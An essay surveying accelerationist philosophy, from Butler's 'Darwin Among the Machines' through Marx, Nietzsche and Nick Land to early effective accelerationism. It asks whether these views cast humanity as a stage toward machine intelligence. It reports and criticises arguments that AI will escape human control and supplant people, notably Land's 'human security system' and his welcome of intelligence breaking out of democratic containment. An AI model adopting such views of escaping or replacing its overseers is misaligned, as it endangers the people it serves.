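# Do accelerationist philosophies treat humanity as a transitional stage toward a superior intelligence?

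## What it means to call humanity a transitional stage

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should intensify the technological and economic processes of modernity, or that nobody can hold them back. Some accelerationists add that biological life, including the human species, is a stage on the way to a superior non-biological intelligence. Others who call themselves accelerationists deny this, or want technology to serve human beings and have no successor in mind. Whether a particular accelerationist philosophy treats humanity as transitional also depends on what "transitional" means.

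A caterpillar is a stage toward a butterfly, and the same animal lives through the change. Scaffolding is a stage toward a building, and the builders take it down when they have finished. Someone who calls humanity transitional might have either picture in mind, or might mean only that humans, like other species, will not last for ever. Four questions separate these meanings:

1. Will something else surpass or replace biological humanity?
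2. Does what follows rank higher than humanity, and by what measure?
3. Should people welcome the change or hasten it?
4. Does anything human continue in what follows?

Calling humanity a transitional stage toward a superior intelligence combines a prediction that something will replace humanity with a judgment that the replacement will be better. That judgment can depend on the measure, since a machine civilisation might use more energy than ours and contain less happiness. Whether to hasten the change is a separate question, because even a person who admires the successor may think that people now alive have a right not to make way for it. Successors could also differ in how much they keep from humanity. One could inherit human memories, values or science, while another might have no connection to humans except that they built it.

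A person can answer yes to the question about replacement and no to the other three. Suppose Ines is a zoologist who has spent her career on islands where rats wiped out the ground-nesting birds. She expects that within three centuries machines able to build copies of themselves will crowd people out by outcompeting them for land and electricity. She does not rank the machines above people, just as she does not rank the rats above the birds. She would close the factories tomorrow if she could. She also sees nothing human in the machines she predicts, which keep none of our memories or aims. Her forecast may be wrong, but her four answers are consistent.

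The ecologist Salvador Pueyo comes close to her position. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes a hypothetical economy with very advanced AI and almost no legal limits on markets. Firms that retain more of their earnings grow faster than their rivals, so competition favours firms that replace their senior managers with software, push wages down to what a worker needs to survive, and pay nothing to human shareholders. Humans lose control of the economy and most of what it produces, even though nobody programs a machine to be hostile. Pueyo regards this as a disaster and argues for degrowth, a smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution. His scenario assumes there are no political or technical obstacles, so it is poor evidence about what will happen, but it shows how a system could displace people without being better than they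 are in any sense they would accept.

### Natural selection, teleology, superintelligence and the singularity

Natural selection is Charles Darwin's explanation of how species become adapted to their surroundings. Organisms differ in their traits, many of which are inherited. Inherited traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common over the generations. The process has no goal, and "fitter" means only better at leaving descendants in a given environment. A tapeworm has no gut, although its distant ancestors had one, and it is as much a product of selection as a hawk. The theory therefore doesn't rank species or place humans near the top. Evolution might still tend toward greater intelligence, but that claim would need separate evidence.

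Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves. We can explain a knife's edge this way because the cutler intended it for cutting. Biologists use a separate word, teleonomy, for goal-directed behaviour that a mechanism such as natural selection produces without any mind that intends the goal. This difference matters for the word "transitional". Fossil apes were a stage toward humans in the sense that humans descend from them, which we can see only by looking back. The claim that apes existed *so that* humans would exist goes much further. Similarly, a person can predict that humans will build machine minds and then die out without supposing that this was humanity's purpose.

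A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Pueyo describes it as more effective than humans in pursuing virtually every goal, which excludes a program that can only play chess, even if it beats world champions. Both descriptions concern only ability, so a superintelligence might be kind or cruel, and it might have no feelings.

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that humans can no longer predict or control it. It is usually described as starting when a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one sooner, and so on. This acceleration fails if each improvement is so much harder than the last that it takes longer to make. Pueyo notes that writers on superintelligence often suggest that a general acceleration of technology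 and society will end in a singularity. Humans would no longer run the world after a singularity, but they would not necessarily die out.

### Extinction with and without a successor

If an asteroid killed every human being and nothing with a comparable mind ever lived on Earth again, humanity would go extinct without a successor. If everyone died but machines made by humans carried on with science and industry, humanity would have a successor. This difference matters most to someone who values intelligence or knowledge wherever it occurs. Someone who cares about particular people, or about the human way of life, will find little comfort in the machines, and even less if the machines did the killing.

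A successor might not last, either. If the machines needed people for repairs and broke down a century after humans died out, the eventual result would be the same as extinction without a successor.

Humanity could also be replaced without a catastrophe. Palaeontologists speak of pseudoextinction when a species disappears from the fossil record because its descendants have changed so much that they count as a new species. *Homo sapiens* could end this way if people altered their bodies and brains a little in each generation. A successor could also take over while humans survived in a subordinate position, as Samuel Butler described in the 1860s.

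### Butler's machines

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, The Press of Christchurch printed a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", treats machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. It argues that machines, from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, had developed far faster than any living thing. Butler suggests that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on organisms, since people keep and improve the ones that serve them. Watches might drive clocks to extinction, he writes, as later animals replaced the great reptiles. He then asks what will succeed man as the ruler of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

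Butler ranks these successors above humans in power and moral self-control, since the machines will be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. He expects humans to be to them what horses and dogs are to humans. People will survive, and will probably be better off tame than they are wild. He expects machines to treat them well because people are on the whole kind to their own animals, and because machines will need people to build, feed and repair them. The appeal to kindness is hard to take at face value, because Butler supports it with the claim that meat-eating has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. The argument that machines will need people is better, but it holds only until machines can reproduce without help, which Butler grants may happen.

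After praising the machines, Butler ends his letter by calling for the destruction of every one of them. He adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun. The joke makes it hard to tell what he himself believes, but in the letter he predicts that machines will surpass humanity, ranks them above it, and urges his readers to fight them.

Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about an imaginary country, which was published anonymously in 1872, according to Fear of the Future's *Erewhon by Samuel Butler*, a page from a web project on Victorian childhood. The novel contains a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, whose fictional author discusses consciousness, which the letter had hardly touched. He argues that an observer of the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have been certain that nothing conscious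 could ever come of it, yet consciousness did develop. He concludes that although machines have little consciousness now, there is no guarantee that they won't have more later.

The treatise supports this with a dilemma. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots toward the light, and certain plants close on a fly but ignore a drop of rain. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, then the higher machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it involves none, then humans descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could likewise descend from unconscious ones. The argument shows only that machine consciousness is possible. Plenty of unconscious things have had no conscious descendants, and the treatise does not explain why some animals did.

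The treatise answers the objection that machines do not breed by comparing them to red clover, which cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee visits it. Clover still has a reproductive system, which includes the bee, and humans may be part of the machines' system in the same way. In *#ACCELERATE#*, a 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing, Mackay and Avanessian describe Butler as asking whether the human might be only "a pollinator of a machine civilization". The comparison with an insect is bleaker than the one with a dog or horse, because an owner looks after a dog, whereas a flower has no regard for the bee and will do without it if another means of pollination turns up. The treatise also lacks the letter's confidence in the machines' morals. It doubts that it will ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine" and calls for destroying the more advanced ones while they are still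 harmless.

### Marx's automatic system

A few years before Butler, Karl Marx wrote about workers as parts of a great machine, in notebooks he did not publish. *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the passage, dates it to February 1858 and traces its usual title, the "Fragment on Machines", to Renato Solmi's 1964 Italian translation. Marx describes the change from hand tools, which workers guide, to the factory, where a single "automatic system of machinery" sets the pace. In the extract reproduced by MR Online (2019), the workers have become the system's "conscious linkages". Elsewhere in the text, in the English edition (Marx 1993), the machinery confronts the individual worker as a "mighty organism".

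Quoted alone, these phrases could come from *Erewhon*. But Marx goes on to distinguish machinery from capital, by which he means machinery and money when their owners use them to profit from other people's labour. He argues in the *Grundrisse* that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money, and that capitalism is not necessarily the best social arrangement for using machines. Capital reduces the labour that each product requires "quite unintentionally", since its owners want more output, not more leisure for the workers. Yet that reduction is the condition of the workers' emancipation, so capital "works towards its own dissolution". For Marx, then, the transitional stage is capitalism, and human beings emerge from it with less work to do and with the machines in their service.

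In the 1970s, the French writer Jacques Camatte started from Marx's description of the factory but, unlike Marx, concluded that people could no longer take the machinery back. As Mackay and Avanessian summarise him, Camatte thought Marx had underestimated capital, which had become independent of human will and turned the human being into a passive part of the machine. He thought no contradiction was left that could bring the system down, so the only response was to abandon it altogether. Much of the later quarrel between accelerationists who keep humanity at the centre and those who do not is also about whether people can take the machinery back.

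### Nietzsche's bridge

Friedrich Nietzsche supplied the best-known image of humanity as a transitional stage. In the prologue to *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, from the 1880s, the prophet Zarathustra tells a market crowd that man is a rope stretched between the animal and the Superman, and that what is great in man is "that he is a bridge and not a goal". He also says that man will be a laughing-stock to the Superman, as the ape is to man.

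Nietzsche was asking which type of human being people ought to cultivate, although his call to overcome man in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* sounds like a forecast of the next species. A few years later, in *The Antichrist*, he wrote that his problem was not what should replace mankind among living creatures, since "man is an end". Higher types had already appeared by lucky accident, so they could hardly be a species of the future. In the next section he calls progress "a false idea" and places the Europeans of his own day well below those of the Renaissance.

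Scholars disagree about how to reconcile these passages. Philosophy Now's *Nietzsche and Evolution* takes the evolutionary language literally and reads the human species as a transition from the ape to an overman in the remote future. Knoll, who translates the same German word as "overhuman", asks more cautiously whether Nietzsche considered the idea of a higher species at some stages of his work. *On the way to the "anti-Darwin"* (2003) holds that the overman is inconceivable without Darwin, even though Nietzsche wanted to be remembered as an "anti-Darwinian". The passages in *The Antichrist* are strong evidence against a literal reading of the late Nietzsche.

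Zarathustra's image of humanity as a bridge fits a machine successor badly. He tells the crowd to remain true to the earth and scorns those who despise the body. He also presents the Superman as something for his listeners to will and work for. In the same speech he calls humanity a rope over an abyss, and he never promises that the crossing will succeed.

### "Accelerate the process", and the name

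Accelerationism takes its verb from a phrase in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe capitalism as a force of "deterritorialization", which *Nick Land*, Pax Americana's essay for Blaze Media's magazine, explains as capital's disruption of traditional social, cultural and political structures. In the passage that accelerationists quote, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is for a country to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the direction the market is already moving. They lean toward going further, and propose to "accelerate the process", words they credit to Nietzsche. The process is the loosening of old codes, territories and social roles, and the passage does not announce a machine intelligence or a species to come after ours. Mackay and Avanessian find the most explicit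 statement of the accelerationist creed in another French writer of the decade, Gilles Lipovetsky, who wanted revolutionaries to complete the rhythm of capital instead of overthrowing it.

None of these writers called himself an accelerationist. The British critic Benjamin Noys gave the word its current theoretical sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), as a label for a tendency he opposed. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", and people who liked the idea began to call themselves accelerationists. Mackay and Avanessian, who edited the anthology published a year later, acknowledge that the term was "initially rather pejoratively used". They define accelerationism as the political heresy that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting and alienating tendencies. Someone could accept this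 definition and still expect humanity to last indefinitely.

Some violent far-right groups also use the word, for a plan to bring down society through terror attacks, and that usage is separate from the philosophies that concern us here. These divide roughly as follows:

- Nick Land, a British philosopher, describes capitalism as an intelligence that outgrows humans.
- Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a Silicon Valley movement begun in 2022 whose members argue from physics and markets for the fastest possible growth of technology and intelligence.
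- Successionists hold that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place as the dominant intelligence.
- Left accelerationists want to redirect technologies developed under capitalism, and to advance them for collective human ends.
- Rationalist accelerationists such as Reza Negarestani argue that taking reason seriously commits humans to revising what "human" means.

Pax Americana's description of left accelerationists as wanting to intensify capitalism in order to end it fits the French writers of the 1970s better than the left accelerationists of 2013. Mackay and Avanessian complain that the left lacks criteria for choosing which elements of the present system could help in a transition to another one, and someone who selects among the elements of capitalism is not trying to intensify all of it. The same four questions apply to transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed the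 biological limits of the human body, and to posthumanists, who question the special rank of humans or ask what might come after them. Most of them don't call themselves accelerationists.

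## Nick Land: capitalism as an intelligence that outgrows humans

Nick Land, born in Britain in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. In 1995 he and his colleague Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and theorists who mixed philosophy with computing, science fiction and the occult. His essays from those years remained obscure until Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier collected them in *Fanged Noumena* (Land, 2011). Urbanomic, which published the book, names "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" among the exemplary texts from the period when accelerationism was forming.

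In these essays Land claims that capitalism is becoming an intelligence. On his account, it is building itself with people as its material and will eventually do without them, although they believe they are using markets and machines for their own ends. He reached this view by arguing against Immanuel Kant.

### Kant, Bataille and the death drive

Kant argued that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves, and that the human mind supplies in advance the forms, such as space, time and causality, in which anything can appear. Land thinks this account puts humanity at the centre of philosophy by assumption. If we can experience the world only on terms our minds have already set, every philosophical inquiry will find humanity at the centre.

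Land's 1988 essay "Kant, Capital and the Prohibition of Incest" compares Kant's theory of knowledge to a colonial economy. As Mackay and Brassier explain it, Kant has to say how the mind can learn anything new from a world whose terms it has already fixed, and capitalism has to draw growth from workers it keeps at a distance. Land's model for the economic half is apartheid, which forced black South Africans into the labour market but made them live elsewhere. At this stage he opposed capital and looked to women to overthrow it by force. The comparison shows that an argument and an economy can have a similar structure, but not that either explains the other. Land's comparison of capitalism with artificial intelligence has the same problem.

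Land found a way out in Kant's own view that artistic geniuses cannot state the rules they follow, since nature works through them. Land takes this as an admission that new things come from impersonal material forces, and he extends it from art to thinking in general, which he calls "something that matter can do". Land found a matching economics in Georges Bataille, the French writer who was the subject of his only book of that period. Ordinary economics starts from scarcity. Bataille, according to Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, started from the sun, which supplies living things with more energy than they need, so the problem is how to get rid of the surplus.

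Land also draws on Sigmund Freud's idea of the death drive. Freud speculated that living things tend to return to the inorganic state from which they came, and that the instinct for self-preservation only makes sure that an organism dies in its own way. In *Fanged Noumena*, Land describes the death drive as "a hydraulic tendency to the dissipation of intensities", not a wish to die, and compares it to "a river's search for the sea". An organism is then like a pool in the river that holds some of the water for a while. In *Drafting the Inhuman*, the philosopher Reza Negarestani writes that for Land this economy of dissipation connects human life under capitalism to a cosmos in which thinking has no special status.

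Linartas Tuomas comes close to identifying a weak point in Land's use of Kant. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, Tuomas (2022) observes that Land scorns the limits Kant set on knowledge but keeps Kant's idea of the thing in itself, fills it with impersonal desire, and then places capital there too. If Kant was right that nobody can know what lies beyond appearances, Land cannot know that desire lies there rather than God, or nothing. Land would answer that he wants to explore the unknown, not to represent it, but he still describes what is there and has to defend that description.

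### Runaway circuits

By 1993 Land had stopped looking to human rebels to destroy human self-importance and had begun to treat capitalism as more effective at doing so. The concept of feedback made this shift possible. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays near one value. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) uses as its main example the way commerce and industry have stimulated each other since the beginning of the modern age, as trade pays for machines and the machines produce more to trade.

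"Circuitries" argues that engineers, who usually regard positive feedback as a fault because it ends in breakdown, have confused two processes. A short-range runaway, such as the howl of a microphone held too near its loudspeaker, grows until something breaks. A long-range runaway changes its own design as it grows, so it can continue where simple growth would have failed. Land's examples include Nietzsche's will to power and the physical structures studied by the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which maintain themselves by using up energy. Capitalism would be another, since it has passed from sailing ships to steam to software without stopping.

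Land concludes that thinking, too, will move to machines. "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering", he writes, meaning cramped places where experiments began. He guessed that artificial intelligence might need a few more decades to surpass biological intelligence, a forecast that seemed eccentric in the early 1990s but no longer does. He also writes that life "is being phased-out into something new" and that we would have to be stupid to think we can stop it. His argument about circuits doesn't support that much confidence. Some runaway processes have redesigned themselves and continued, but many others have collapsed, and people inside one can't tell from its survival so far which it will do.

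### The human security system

"Machinic Desire" (1993) opens with the scene in the film *Blade Runner* in which a replicant, an artificial person, shoots the examiner whose test is meant to expose him. Land expects replicants to overthrow what he calls the human security system, the whole set of arrangements, from the skin to the state, by which human beings try to stay in control and stay the same. He builds the concept from Freud, who pictured the simplest organism as a small sac with a hardened outer layer that keeps most of the world out. Land describes this organism as a miniature city-state, and he finds the same defensive pattern in the ego, the family, the nation and the global order. Each admits the outside only after making it safe, as the mind does with experience in Kant's philosophy. Triple Ampersand (2025) explains the system as negative feedback, which resists everything foreign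 and always tends toward balance.

Capital gets past these defences because people want what it offers. Land argues that "greed" is the wrong word for what drives a tycoon trying to double ten billion dollars, because no personal need could explain the effort. He describes the tycoon as a servo-mechanism, a component that keeps a larger machine on course. Epoch notes that Land doesn't deny that trade, empire, finance and industrial labour are real, but increasingly treats them as surface effects of this larger process.

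Land borrows a hypothesis about the origin of life to show how one kind of thing can grow inside another and then replace it. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves with variations. In his account, carbon molecules formed on the crystals and at first depended on them, then took over more of the copying until they no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that machines have the same relationship to humans as the carbon molecules had to the crystals. Land agrees and concludes, in the essay's best-known claim, that what humans experience as the history of capitalism is an invasion by an artificial intelligence that "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources".

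He adds that the invasion comes from the future, an idea linked to what he and his colleagues called hyperstition, fictions that help to make themselves real. The claim about assembly does not depend on this idea. Firms that replace clerks or their managers with programs do so to cut costs, and thousands of such decisions can produce a machine economy without anyone intending it. This resembles Pueyo's scenario of firms that automate away their own managers, but Pueyo calls the result a disaster, while Land welcomes it.

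The clay analogy has two defects. Cairns-Smith's hypothesis remains unproven, and clay crystals, unlike humans, could not see what was happening to them or do anything about it. Land therefore needs a second argument, the human security system, which treats whatever people do to defend themselves as a symptom. On this account, someone who objects that her children's lives matter more than the growth of markets is reacting as an immune system does to an infection. Even if so, her objection may still be correct, since the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and Land's own enthusiasm for capital must have causes too.

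### "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future"

Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk at a Warwick conference in spring 1994. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports that most of the audience was tired from a rave the night before and that few people understood him. He began by describing the Earth as "captured by a technocapital singularity", a process that started when Renaissance reason and ocean navigation combined with trade. In his account, technology and markets then speed each other up, social order crumbles, and politicians try to regain control as "markets learn to manufacture intelligence".

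Land's famous sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," comes directly after a list of dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. He says that culture passes through thresholds of compression as it approaches the singularity, and the gaps between his dates halve each time, from 256 years down to 1. If the halving continues, infinitely many more thresholds fit within one further year, so the series ends in 2012, the date that Mackay and Brassier also give for when Land's circuit reaches infinite density.

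In context, the sentence describes where a curve ends, and as a prediction tied to a date, it failed. The curve was weak evidence anyway, because anyone who picks the end point first can find events to fit a halving series. Land does not say in the essay what happened in 1756 or 1884.

"Nothing human" could also mean that everyone will die or that whoever survives will no longer be human. The essay has passages that fit both readings. Land speaks of the biosphere dissolving into the technosphere, which sounds like extinction, but he also describes workers becoming cyborgs and young people whose skin grows mottled where it joins with machines. His main concern is control. He says that capital retains human characteristics only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and he reverses Zarathustra's teaching that man is something to be overcome. Nietzsche meant people to do the overcoming, whereas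 in "Meltdown" capital does it and man is just "a problem, drag".

### Are capitalism and artificial intelligence the same thing?

Twenty years later, in a short conference address, Land said that a single question had guided all his work since the 1990s. *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014) explains the question through two debates, one about artificial intelligence and one about capitalism. Researchers in artificial life and robotics had found that complex behaviour can emerge from simple parts that nobody coordinates, as in Stuart Kauffman's work with randomly wired circuits and in robots built from very simple components. Defenders of free markets say much the same about economies. Both groups also face opponents who want controls, and Land notes that some people who used to build artificial intelligence now assume it is coming and ask how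 to protect humanity from it. He ends by asking whether capitalism and artificial intelligence can usefully be separated. In a 2017 interview cited by Tuomas, he said outright that they are the same process.

With one premise from "Meltdown", where markets learn, the argument runs:

1. Capitalism and artificial intelligence both organise themselves, without a central plan.
2. Both learn by selection, keeping what works and discarding what does not.
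3. Both escape the people who try to regulate them.
4. They are therefore one process, heading toward one end.

The premise about self-organisation is partly true. Nobody plans the bread supply of a large city, and automatic training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside a neural network. Land deserves some credit because in "Meltdown" he favoured networks that learn, when many researchers still hoped to program intelligence as rules. But people maintain the conditions that both processes need. A market depends on courts and currencies, and a network depends on engineers who choose its data and decide what counts as a mistake.

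Selection is a weaker parallel between markets and AI training. Markets close firms that lose money and let others copy the survivors. Training gradually adjusts a single network to make fewer errors, which is more like practising the piano than like natural selection. Training also rewards accuracy, while markets reward profit, and a company can make money from software that is often wrong or fail to sell software that is accurate.

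Land's evidence that capitalism escapes control is that calls for control return in every generation. Their return shows that people keep worrying, and perhaps that earlier controls did not satisfy them, but not that the controls had no effect. Land grants that capitalism has met with "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". In another 1990s essay, "CyberGothic", he remarks that human history continues into the middle of the twenty-first century in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* only because a special police force holds machine intelligence back.

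Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can share a form of organisation and still be distinct. For example, a rumour and an influenza outbreak may spread through a town along the same curve, but a vaccine can work only against the influenza.

A better argument for Land's conclusion is that investment and artificial intelligence have each become part of how the other works. Investors pay for artificial intelligence because they expect a return, and it helps them find returns. Land's favourite case is bitcoin, a digital currency whose users earn money by doing the computing that keeps it running. He calls this arrangement "techonomic" in *Crypto-Current*, his study of bitcoin. In the passage that Pax Americana quotes, he points out that exploiting bitcoin's economic opportunities automatically reinforces its technical operation. The technology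 is hard to separate from the market in this case, but most artificial intelligence is not like bitcoin. An army or a university can build it without expecting a profit, and capitalism existed for centuries without it. The fact that capitalism and artificial intelligence now depend on each other does not make them one thing.

Land can avoid the difficulty through how he defines capital. He came close to doing so in 2017, when he wrote that anything able to feed social acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". On that definition, a government laboratory that outpaced every private firm would count as capital, and so would any artificial intelligence that sped things up. No counterexample could then refute the identity, but it would no longer imply anything about banks, shareholders or markets in the ordinary sense.

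Capital may also not be a single thing. Another paragraph of *Crypto-Current*, also quoted by Pax Americana, describes capital as "essentially capitals, at war". Land could reply that a mind is also made of competing parts, and in "Circuitries" he describes the unconscious as a swarm without unity. But the parts of a brain all depend on the survival of one body, which limits how far they compete, and rival firms have no such shared constraint.

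Other critics doubt that capitalism behaves as Land says. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* objects that it has delivered slightly better consumer gadgets amid political inertia and ecological collapse, and that the engine he admired "has run dry". The latter claim is less convincing now, since The New Yorker reports that building artificial intelligence accounted for almost forty per cent of American economic growth as of 2025. Tuomas's objection, which sets Land's singularity against the climate crisis, holds up better. A process that still runs on mines, power stations and human labour could wreck what it depends on before it could run without people.

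### Organisms, animals and the word "superior"

Land rejects the idea that humans, or any other species, stand at the top of nature. He writes in "Meltdown" that there is "no true biological primitiveness", since every living system has been evolving for equally long. He seems to favour bacteria, which pass genes to their neighbours as well as their offspring. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that complex cells arose when some microbes came to live inside others. Land retells this as a story about security, in which bacteria took refuge in emergency capsules as oxygen poisoned the atmosphere. The capsules, from which plants, animals and people all descend, then locked their genes away in a nucleus.

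In his earlier essays on Kant, Land uses "animality" for the inventive, impersonal intelligence that human reason tries to discipline. Mackay and Brassier stress that he does not mean a return to something simpler. This does little to raise the status of animals, because Land puts them on a level with humans by denying importance to both. He treats both as temporary arrangements of matter, and animals have no more claim on the coming intelligence than humans do.

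There is good evidence that the word "superior" comes from Land's readers, who often say he welcomes a superior intelligence. He writes that "we no longer judge at all, we function" and that criteria from outside the market process don't apply to it. In 2017 he called the process "inherently nihilistic" because it has no meaning beyond its own growth, which doesn't imply that a machine is better than a person.

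Land does rank the successor above humanity, by its intelligence and its power to spread and escape control, though he seldom calls it "superior". He calls brains mediaeval villages and human knowledge an obsolescent peculiarity, which he would not do if he thought the two kinds of intelligence were merely different. He also calls humanity "a loathsome dream", and in "Meltdown" he says that for an infection "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion". In these essays he gives no reason why anyone should care about that measure. He comes nearer to giving one in his later argument against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

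### Unconditional accelerationism

In 2017 Land praised a group of younger writers who called their position unconditional accelerationism, or U/Acc. Left accelerationists want to turn technology toward social ends, and right accelerationists want to free capital from the state. Unconditional accelerationists reject both programmes because they deny that anybody can steer the process. They take literally Land's statement that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

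Unconditional accelerationism is more consistent than Land's own position because its adherents can simply watch. In "Machinic Desire", Land called for "ever more uninhibited marketization", but if capital will prevail whatever people do, there is no point in telling them to help. Brassier, once Land's student and later his critic, has raised the related question of who is left to act once Land has dissolved the human agent.

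The position, though, relies on two meanings of "steer", to control something fully and to influence it. It is plausible that no government controls the world economy, but it doesn't follow that nothing any government does will affect which machines get built, how soon, or who lives through it, which is a much stronger claim. Nobody directs the traffic of a whole city, for example, but a speed limit still changes how many people die in it. Land's own later politics are also hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, since someone who thought political choices made no difference would have little reason to care whether a state was democratic.

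### Reactionary prophet or critic of human vanity

After leaving Warwick, Land had a breakdown, moved to Shanghai and turned to the far right. His 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave a name and a philosophical basis to neo-reaction, an online movement against democracy. The movement's other leading writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants states to operate as businesses. Many readers know Land only from this period.

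Vincent Lê, who published a book on Land, *Unknown Lands*, in 2025, argues in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) that Land kept the same motive each time he changed sides. In Lê's account, Land wanted to criticise human narcissism by confronting people with the fact that neither they nor their ideals will survive. Around 1988 Land expected revolutionaries to make this criticism, and by 1993 he expected technology to do it better. Lê uses this motive to separate Land from two other groups called accelerationist. White supremacist terrorists want to restore an order with themselves on top, and Silicon Valley optimists believe, in Marc Andreessen's words about the techno-capital machine, that "It serves us." Lê calls Land's original philosophy an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", in which no group of people ends up on top and the machine does not serve humans.

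Land's texts from the 1990s support Lê on both counts. In "Making It with Death", Land describes Nazism as a politics of effort and control, devoted to race and fatherland, and therefore as the opposite of letting go. His opposition to human-centred thought also appears in the title of Overy's (2015) thesis, *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*. Tuomas agrees that there was no fundamental break, but he thinks the constant is Land's preoccupation with capital.

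Lê's reading fits the later work less well. In 2013 Land wrote that the planet held two basic human types, "autistic nerds" who could take part in the emerging economy and everybody else. This ranking by usefulness to technology flatters some people, which a critic of human narcissism should find suspicious. Verso's *On Nick Land* does not treat the later positions as present from the start, and compares a writer's career to a walk through forking paths. This seems the safer approach, because Land's hostility to human-centred thinking continues from the early work to the later but does not require authoritarian government. Other members of his Warwick group, such as Mark Fisher, moved to the left from the same beginnings.

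Land's audience has grown as AI has developed. Andreessen has called him his favourite philosopher. In October 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and a guest spent nearly half an hour on air discussing Land's ideas, which the guest summed up as using AI to build the demons of the Book of Revelation. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona dates this growth to when technology billionaires and far-right thinkers took up ideas that had seemed like fringe raving. Spike suggests a less dramatic explanation, that Land was partly right. In its account, technology and capital are subjugating people by slowly eroding thought and protection at work, without a singularity.

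Early in 2026 Land travelled to San Francisco for his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. The New Yorker's reporter found him delighted, speaking of "holy, holy, holy capitalism" and of intelligence breaking out from democratic containment. At an investment fund whose founder says AI makes its trades, Land was especially taken with an executive who was working hard to automate his own job. When Yarvin wondered on stage whether people without work might sell their organs, Land replied that robot overlords would not need any. He was vaguer about the near term. He agreed with Yarvin that nobody knew where things were going, and said "muddling through" described the present world.

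Later that evening the musician Grimes asked Land whether people could direct machines toward human ends, or whether AI would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to stop it and see more beauty. Land told the group that human desire is a vessel for ends people don't control, and predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". He did not say that it would be more beautiful, and a sufficiently persuasive machine could presumably convince her even if it were not.

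### Land's answers to the four questions

Land predicts that something else will soon surpass or replace biological humanity. He doesn't make clear whether people will die out or change until nothing human remains, and the only firm date he gave has passed.

Land ranks what follows humanity above it in intelligence and in the capacity to grow and escape control. He offers no moral measure and regards the demand for one as a reflex of the human security system.

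Land welcomes the prospect of capitalism outgrowing humans, and in the 1990s he urged people to speed up the market, although there is little point in such advice if, as he believes, nobody can master the process. Triple Ampersand (2019) attributes his welcome to the influence of Bataille, from whom he took the idea that people crave extreme experiences and so could find satisfaction in their own annihilation. That may be true of Land, but it is poor evidence that the people who would be annihilated with him feel the same way.

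In Land's account, the successor to humanity assembles itself from human labour, money, techniques and desires, but nothing else human continues in it. It inherits no human purpose and owes its makers nothing. Land is unusual among those who describe humanity as scaffolding because he sides with the successor, though he is human himself.

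## Effective accelerationism: the argument from thermodynamics

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon admits that the announcement was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about advanced AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, soon took up the idea.

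Land welcomed the machines without claiming that they would be good. Verdon thinks physics gives people a reason to welcome them. He and a colleague set out that reason in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they describe as quickly put together. The main argument runs:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has done this.
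2. Life began this way, and evolution is a special case of the process, because more copies of an organism use up more free energy.
3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets living things spot patterns that help them to get resources.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence as well.
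5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The two authors take the point about capitalism from Land, whom they credit in a note, but they measure success differently. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile account, reports that Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy of its planet, type 2 that of its star, and type 3 that of its galaxy.

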